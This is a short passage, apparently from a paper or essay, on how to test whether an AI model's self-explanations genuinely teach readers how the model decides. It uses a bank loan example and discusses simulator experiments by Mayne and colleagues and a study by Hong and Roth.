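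Suppose a bank's staff predict its loan model better after reading that it has become stricter about seasonal work. They can recognise seasonal workers from the job codes on the application forms, but a regulator without the list of codes gains nothing from the same sentence. The sentence should help once the regulator has the list, because only background knowledge was missing. A code book would also let the regulator read an explanation that merely encodes the decision on one application, but the regulator would still learn nothing about how the model decides. An evaluator could distinguish the two kinds of explanation by giving a new reader the missing background and then testing that reader on cases without explanations.

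Mayne and colleagues' main experiment meets the requirement better than the other evidence does. Explanations improved average accuracy in 89 of the 90 combinations of 18 task models and five simulators, the exception being GPT-5 mini's predictions of Qwen 3 0.6B. The explanations that models learned from CHIVE's reports fail the requirement, because the gain was positive for some simulators and negative for others. But Mayne and colleagues' five simulators are all language models and may share background that people lack. The students in Hong and Roth's study, who read a different set of self-explanations, gained only about two points.
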